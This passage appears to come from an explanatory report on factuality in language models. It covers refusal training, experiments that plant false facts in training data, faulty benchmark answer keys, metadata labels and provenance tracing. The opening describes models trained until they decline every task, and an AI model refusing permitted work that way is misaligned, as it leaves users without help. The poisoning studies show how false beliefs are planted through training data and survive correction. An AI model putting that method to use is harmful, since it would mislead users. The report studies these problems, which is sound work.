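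In practice, training may not settle at the intended threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for declining directly controls the trade-off, while *KARL* (2026) finds that fixed rewards balance accuracy and refusals poorly. At worst, the model declines everything. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced this collapse with standard algorithms in a maze task, where a small network could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. When retreating earned a reward of 0.4, the network retreated every time within a few training steps. Once a model almost always declines, it rarely produces a successful attempt for training to reward.

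Arora and colleagues changed the objective to

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success, $p_E$ the probability of an error, and $c$ the desired caution. As success becomes very rare, $\log p_S$ falls steeply, so the training still pushes the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. If the comparison model attempted every problem, about 21 per cent of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds of the answers that the cautious model gave. These were mathematics problems, however, and a model may find it easier to notice that a calculation has stalled than that a remembered date is wrong.

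Refusal training suits gaps in a model's knowledge better than its false beliefs. A model that has learned a coherent error may be as confident in it as in a true fact. R-Tuning would relabel a question about that error if the question were in the training set, but the model's uncertainty would not lead it to decline similar questions outside the set.

### A false answer that rarely reaches the decision

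Most of these studies check whether a model's answer is right. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether the answer to a direct question predicts the decisions that depend on it. They trained copies of the same model on two matched sets of short sentences. One set included true statements about the capitals of 11 countries, and the other included false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", in the same positions and sentence templates. They also trained another copy on the true set with a different random seed to measure how much two truthfully trained models disagree by chance.

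The main experiment added 1,000 false statements about the capital of each chosen country. In the runs with the two smallest models, the text also kept 465 true statements about each capital, so about 68 per cent of the statements about an altered capital were false. The false statements made up about 35 per cent of all the training text, far more than any realistic corpus would contain.

The direct test gave the model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the true and false capitals. The decision test was a guessing game that never appeared in training. Each board had eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. Without seeing the board, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then used its answers to choose a card.

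The rule works like an error-correcting code. Each card has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and the rule picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer cannot change the result. If the model answered every question as though Berlin were the capital of France, the rule would always pick Berlin. Because the rule never changes, any difference in which card it picks must come from the model's answers.

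| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card chosen, true training | False card chosen, false training | Right card chosen, true training | Right card chosen, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
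| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, though the Kimi model uses only 3 billion of its 48 at a time. After training on the false capital, the models preferred it in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct tests. But they chose it in games only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on the true capital. These are averages over five training runs, and some are imprecise. For Qwen3.5-9B, the 2.4-point increase is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

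The rule's error correction explains only part of the gap. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answer matched the false one on just 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after training on the truth. A likely reason is that the direct test, unlike the game, resembled the training sentences. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on rewordings of one description repeats a claim more readily than it uses the claim elsewhere.

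False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the false capital. Gemma chose the right card 26.4 points less often, but chose the false card only 10.3 points more often. If some of its answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest overall pattern may be Madrid's. A test that counted only choices of the false card would miss most of this damage.

### Passing the direct test

False training also changed decisions in cases where the model still preferred the true answer. With 500 added statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed the smallest model's choice from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such boards in the next model up. By comparison, two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards at the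 smallest size and one or two at the next.

The direct test records only which capital is more probable, so it does not show large changes in how much more probable it is. In the cases that the smallest model still passed after false training, the ratio of the false capital's probability per token to the true one's had risen from about one hundred-millionth to about 86 per cent. Cases that passed and cases that failed had nearly the same excess of changed decisions (6.1 and 6.6 points), although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

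Broad exams would not have revealed the problem either. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU after training on false capitals, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true ones. Most of the loss therefore came from forgetting, which further training can cause even when every statement is true.

### Correcting the fact

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models. Leaving the falsehoods out of further training did not help. After 2,048 updates on text that did not mention the altered countries, Qwen models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

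In one study, training on true statements restored a model's direct answers but not its performance on a card-picking test. The Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had been trained on data in which false statements replaced all the true ones about 11 capitals. After correction, it preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of direct tests. But it picked the right card on only 10.8 per cent of boards, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Models without the false training scored 88.4 per cent on the card test after the same correction.

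The correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question, rather than left the false belief in place. The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" to about half of the questions whether or not that was right, and did badly even on questions whose answer was the same for both capitals. Before correction, these models had still picked the right card on 81.1 to 93.5 per cent of boards. The damage appeared only in models that had previously learned the falsehoods.

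A second study kept the true statements and added false ones beside them, which is closer to a real corpus. Correction then brought the accuracy of direct answers to 98.8 per cent, and the models still chose the right card on 82.7 per cent of boards, down from 88.8. But some trace of the falsehood remained. When Tian and Rizoiu told the corrected models to use the false capital, those that had earlier been trained on false statements did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the others.

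The dramatic result therefore comes from one small model, three training runs and an unusual corpus with no true statements about the altered capitals. Llama and Gemma models also became worse at decision tasks after correction, but their truthfully trained copies did too, so false training doesn't explain the decline. The experiments still show that a developer cannot confirm a repair by asking the model only for the corrected fact.

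### The story without the number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim from real life. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires deliberately.

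The researchers trained separate copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The paper's main text names Qwen3.5, but its appendix describes a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The false passages made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens. Each copy then wrote summaries, opinions and briefings in response to 12 prompts, ten of which did not mention arson. In a separate test, the researchers asked for the number of people charged, which was in fact no more than 50, and checked whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100, as a decision rule might.

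| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of charges | Wrong threshold decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Answers often kept the false story but changed its number. Only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the figure 183, while others gave figures such as 13 or 133. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. In the separate test, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 as training continued, but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Wrong decisions also became more common with neutral text, so some of that rise had another cause.

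The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led to the false claim. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson led to the claim in 7 of 12 answers. Passages that gave the inflated number but described the charges correctly never did. A fact-checker who verified only the number would have approved the more harmful text.

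Training on corrected posts mostly kept the model from inventing arrests, but half the answers gave a wrong number of charges, often 14. These models had never been trained on the false posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrected posts could undo the damage. The samples were also small. Across the three training runs on false posts, the model asserted arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers.

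### Errors in the answer key

Many test questions have uncertain answers. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of the MMLU exam's 57 subjects for unclear wording, no correct option or several, and wrong answer keys. After adjusting for subject size, they estimated that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions did, and about a third of the 100 had the wrong answer marked as correct.

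Removing the faulty questions changed some rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first as its score went from 57 to 93 per cent. In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the answers.

SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, needed similar work. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the test's 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed most of the others for reasons other than errors, such as repetition. The original included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, says that short questions make accuracy easier to measure but leave open whether better short answers mean better long ones.

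They then compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145, or 12 per cent, mostly because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. The rate is probably lower in the full test, because they had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct answer can be marked wrong if the key is faulty. They also replaced some exact numbers with acceptable ranges, which alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

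*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found many more wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks by analysing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when a question is sound, but tend to match it less often when the key is wrong. The method fits both patterns to the answers to each question and ranks the questions by how much better the wrong-key pattern fits. Of the 200 most suspicious questions with a clear verdict, 95 per cent had a wrong key, according to GPT-5.4. Many of the errors came unchanged from older datasets that the benchmarks reused.

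This method would miss a misconception that strong models share with the person who wrote the answer key, because the models would match the wrong answer in the key. GPT-5.4 might share the misconception too.

When models are very accurate, faulty answer keys and grading can account for most of their recorded errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 apparent mistakes on three sets of physics problems and attributed 148 of them to faulty questions or faulty grading. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) found that 371 of 406 answers marked wrong on simple questions about dates and events were correct, because the key listed only one of several right answers. These figures cover only the answers that the auditors examined, so they are not error rates for whole benchmarks.

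### What a score of 95 per cent can show

Suppose that a test has one right answer per question but the wrong key for a share $e$ of them. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the sound questions and matches a share $m$ of the wrong keys, then

$$\text{score}=(1-e)\,a+e\,m.$$

With $e=0.05$, a perfect model would score 95 per cent, because it would never match a wrong key. But a less accurate model could get the same score:

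| Share of wrong keys the model matches | Accuracy on sound questions | True accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95–100% |
| Half | 97.4% | 92.5–95% |
| All | 94.7% | 90% |

The last column has ranges because an answer that differs from a wrong key may be right or may be wrong in another way. A reported accuracy of 95 per cent could therefore mean a true accuracy anywhere from 90 to 100 per cent. More questions would reduce the effect of chance but not narrow this range if the share of wrong keys stayed the same.

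Label errors also hide improvements. Suppose 5 per cent of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, and a model's answers never match those keys. If factuality training halves the model's error rate on the other questions from 4 to 2 per cent, its score rises from 91.2 to 93.1 per cent, so its reported errors fall by only about a fifth.

Wrong answer keys do less harm to comparisons when they affect all models alike. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that leading models had disagreed on or that every model had missed. A language model flagged 125 of the answer keys as faulty. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 tested models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. Rankings are less reliable if one model matches the wrong keys more often than the others do, because it has learned the same misconceptions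 or has seen the test.

If 5 per cent of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model can score 97 per cent only by matching at least two-fifths of the wrong keys, so such a score would be a warning sign. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (one trained to score other models' answers), agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Its training data may have included the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. In either case, correcting the labels would lower its score.

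## Does knowing where a text came from help?

Nobody can check most of a web corpus claim by claim, but developers usually have the web address of every page, which is a simple form of provenance. They can attach it to the text as a label during training, and people can use it afterwards to look for the source of an answer. Labels seem to help a model learn more from the same amount of text, but there is much less evidence that they make its outputs truer. When people find a document that matches an output, the document itself may be wrong.

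### Marking the useful text

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies so they could calculate how much each model had learned. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Software picked nearly all these details at random, so a model could not work them out and had to store them. Not counting the name, each biography held about 47.6 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Models that trained on each biography 100 times stored about one bit per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold at most about 2.1 million biographies.

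The researchers then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. The model still trained on every useful biography 100 times, but it stored only about a twentieth as much about those people as it did without the junk. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography recovered much of the loss.

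| Training text | Times each useful biography appeared | Useful knowledge stored, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 1/20 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 1/1.3 |
| Junk, with useful text marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| Junk, with useful text marked | 300 | 1 |
| Junk that repeats only 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. They argue that if every page carried its domain name, a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the junk in their experiment differed from the useful text only in how often each person appeared, not in accuracy, so the experiment measured stored knowledge rather than truth. A propaganda site can also repeat the same stories in many wordings, and a label might help a model store those claims just as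 well.

### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested labels on real web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put each page's domain name before its text and computed the loss only on the text. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. Without this last stage, the model averaged 50.3 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels.

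With the last stage, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens, while an unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. This is mainly a gain in training efficiency. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but the unlabelled model reached 37.8 with more training. Chance could explain much of the difference, because each model had only one run and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions.

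When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. A random string has no reputation, so it must be enough for the label to show which documents belong together. The model may still have learned from the documents that some groups were more useful than others, and the researchers leave this open.

Labels also affected the model's later answers. On a common-sense test, the labelled model scored 54.7 per cent with no web address before the question, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This resembles the earlier evidence that a model continues a text differently depending on the kind of author the text suggests.

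*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with either full web addresses or educational-value scores in tenths of a point needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score of an unlabelled model trained on 100 billion. Rounding the educational score to a whole number removed the benefit, and using both labels together gave no further gain. None of the nine tests was designed to catch common falsehoods, so this study also measured efficiency.

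Labels can also make models worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained on artificial languages with and without labels. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of the text from a short prompt, but did about as well as the others when the prompt was long. If the same holds for real text, training with labels could make models worse at answering short factual questions, which provide little context.

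Developers have adopted the method anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes labelling every training example with its content type, language, domain and source. The model's developers say they do this because labels make the next token easier to predict and speed up learning.

### Learning which source to rely on

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring truth, described in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two random tags, one used only for definitions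 that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. All the definitions were correct. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first stage.

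The effect was small, although it held across 20 runs and was stronger in larger models. But when the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

In another version, definitions with the reliable tag were correct for only 95 per cent of people, and those with the unreliable tag were wrong for 95 per cent. The model then adopted the reliable tag's false definitions more readily than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. A model that learns to rely on a good source can therefore also learn that source's mistakes.

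These tags worked because the training text gave each one a track record. Li and colleagues likewise found that a model's preference between made-up source names depended on which source had agreed with other texts. Written warnings have no such record, and placing them at the top of finetuning documents did little to stop a model from learning plausible falsehoods.

### Tracing exact words

*Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a way for a model to name its sources. During further pretraining, each document's title follows its text, so the model learns to produce a title after a statement. But the model predicts the title as it predicts any other text, so it could attach a plausible title to a claim it made up.

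A search of the training data avoids this problem. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*, searches everything that certain Olmo models were trained on, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, and the software drops any that lies inside a longer match.
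2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. It multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long stretches with rare words over phrases such as "it was one of the".
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
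5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts words shared with the question and answer and gives rare words more weight.

The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. The software can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, and about 42 halvings reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one. Tracing an answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

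Exact matching fails when the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool in mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the true source's position in the list), because every renamed variable broke up the match. Facts pose a similar problem, since people and places have several names. *LMEnt* found that searching for passages by the person or thing they mention beat searching for strings in 66 to 80 per cent of cases.

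### A match in a false document

Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and a reader can open a matching document to see which website it came from.

Suppose a travel site wrongly wrote, "The Space Needle was built for the 1964 World's Fair," five other sites copied the sentence, and a model repeats it. The software finds the sentence in six documents. It keeps the sentence because "Needle" and "1964" are fairly rare, then retrieves all six pages and ranks them highly because they share so many words with the answer. The reader sees six highly relevant matches for a false statement. Every step has worked correctly, but none compares the year with a reference.

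A true answer can produce a weaker match. If the model writes that "Seattle's famous tower opened in time for the fair of 1962", the software may find only short fragments because no page contains that exact wording. A match can also come from a page that quotes the false sentence to correct it. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that the matching documents are not evidence for an answer or proof of what caused it. The trace is still useful here because a reader who opens the six pages may notice that they are copies and that none belongs to the tower's owners.

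### Estimating which documents changed an answer

Influence methods estimate how an answer would change if a document had been missing from the training data. The direct test is to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive to do for each one. The methods instead use the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The estimated influence of document $d$ on answer $q$ is

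$$I(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d).$$

Here $\nabla L(d)$ is the gradient for the document and $\nabla L(q)$ is the gradient for the answer. Training on the document changes the weights to lower the document's loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the same change also makes the answer more probable, and the score is high. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It is too large to compute for a language model, so each method approximates it differently.

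In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied their method, TrackStar, to an eight-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. For 5,415 facts, they compared the passages TrackStar ranked highest with those BM25 found. They measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the right answer.

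| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage | Rise in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

The word search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer more. Many of them only made the answer more likely in a general way. For example, for the question of where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the top passage was about a baroque orchestra in Amsterdam. Passages that state the fact and passages that change the answer overlapped more in larger models and after longer training.

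Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. The search found passages stating the answer in only 28.5 per cent of cases, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information, not falsehoods copied from a page. But TrackStar's top ten results also lacked a supporting passage for nearly half of the true facts, so it may have missed some passages that stated the wrong answers.

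### Why the supporting documents rank low

Part of the mismatch comes from how the methods calculate their scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. They found that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well:

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}},\qquad L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

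If the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the key token a probability $p$ of 0.99, that token's gradient is only 1 per cent as large as it would be under the alternative loss $L_{\text{odds}}$. The document that taught the fact then seems unimportant because the model learned the fact so well. Averaging over all of a document's tokens weakens the signal further.

Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. Across six methods, the share of true source documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also tested the new loss on a separate set of real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and training again. With one method, accuracy fell by 40 per cent instead of 8, so the documents ranked highest under the new loss mattered more. Both tests used finetuning. Tracing still became harder when many documents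 stated the same fact.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported the facts the first had learned. They removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by just 3.2 points, from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

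That small fall is the net result of larger changes. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second failed on 261 of those, or two-fifths. It made up much of the loss by getting about 160 others right, partly because removing "Warsaw" also removed a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there was only one run of each model. The supporting sentences therefore mattered a good deal, but without them the second model still got three-fifths of the facts the first had learned right.

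The influence scores are consistent with this. Among the ten most influential sentences for each answer, 19 per cent mentioned both halves of the fact and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a similar result for larger models. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

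### Who can trace an answer

OLMoTrace would work for any model, but it requires all of the model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models, so anyone can trace their answers. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so only they could run the same search. The summaries that EU law requires them to publish do not include the text. Influence methods need the model's weights as well as the data, so publishing the weights alone, as Meta has done for its Llama models, is not enough for either method.

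Outsiders can search Common Crawl instead, but finding a page there does not show that a developer trained on it. Developers also have reasons not to make their data searchable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the training data easier to find.

### What provenance cannot supply

Even a complete record of sources would not settle which claims are true. Suppose that an encyclopedia is right 98 per cent of the time and forum posts 70 per cent, and that they disagree on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and neither answer is likelier beforehand, the odds in favour of the encyclopedia are

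$$\frac{0.98/0.02}{0.70/0.30}=21,$$

which is a probability of about 95 per cent. Someone who always sided with the encyclopedia would be wrong in about one such dispute in 22. If five posts reached the same answer independently, the encyclopedia's chance of being right would fall to 41 per cent. If four of them had copied the fifth, it would still be 95 per cent.

A good record of provenance would distinguish these two cases, but a web address often does not, because it identifies the site that published a text and not its original author. Models also handle repetition badly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. The experiment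 tested prompts, not training, though copied pages raise the same difficulty in a corpus.

A source's reliability also depends on the subject. A government website may be accurate about passport fees but misleading about the government's own conduct. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that the makers of Learn2Discern, a test of how models weigh news outlets, consider this a core limitation of giving each source a single rating.

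Many true outputs have no single source. One question in the TrackStar study was about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The most influential passage stated only that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could reasonably infer Dutch. Similarly, a model might correctly infer from text that ends before 2023 that NATO has 32 members. A search of that text would find no sentence giving 32 as the current number, but many giving the outdated answer, 30.
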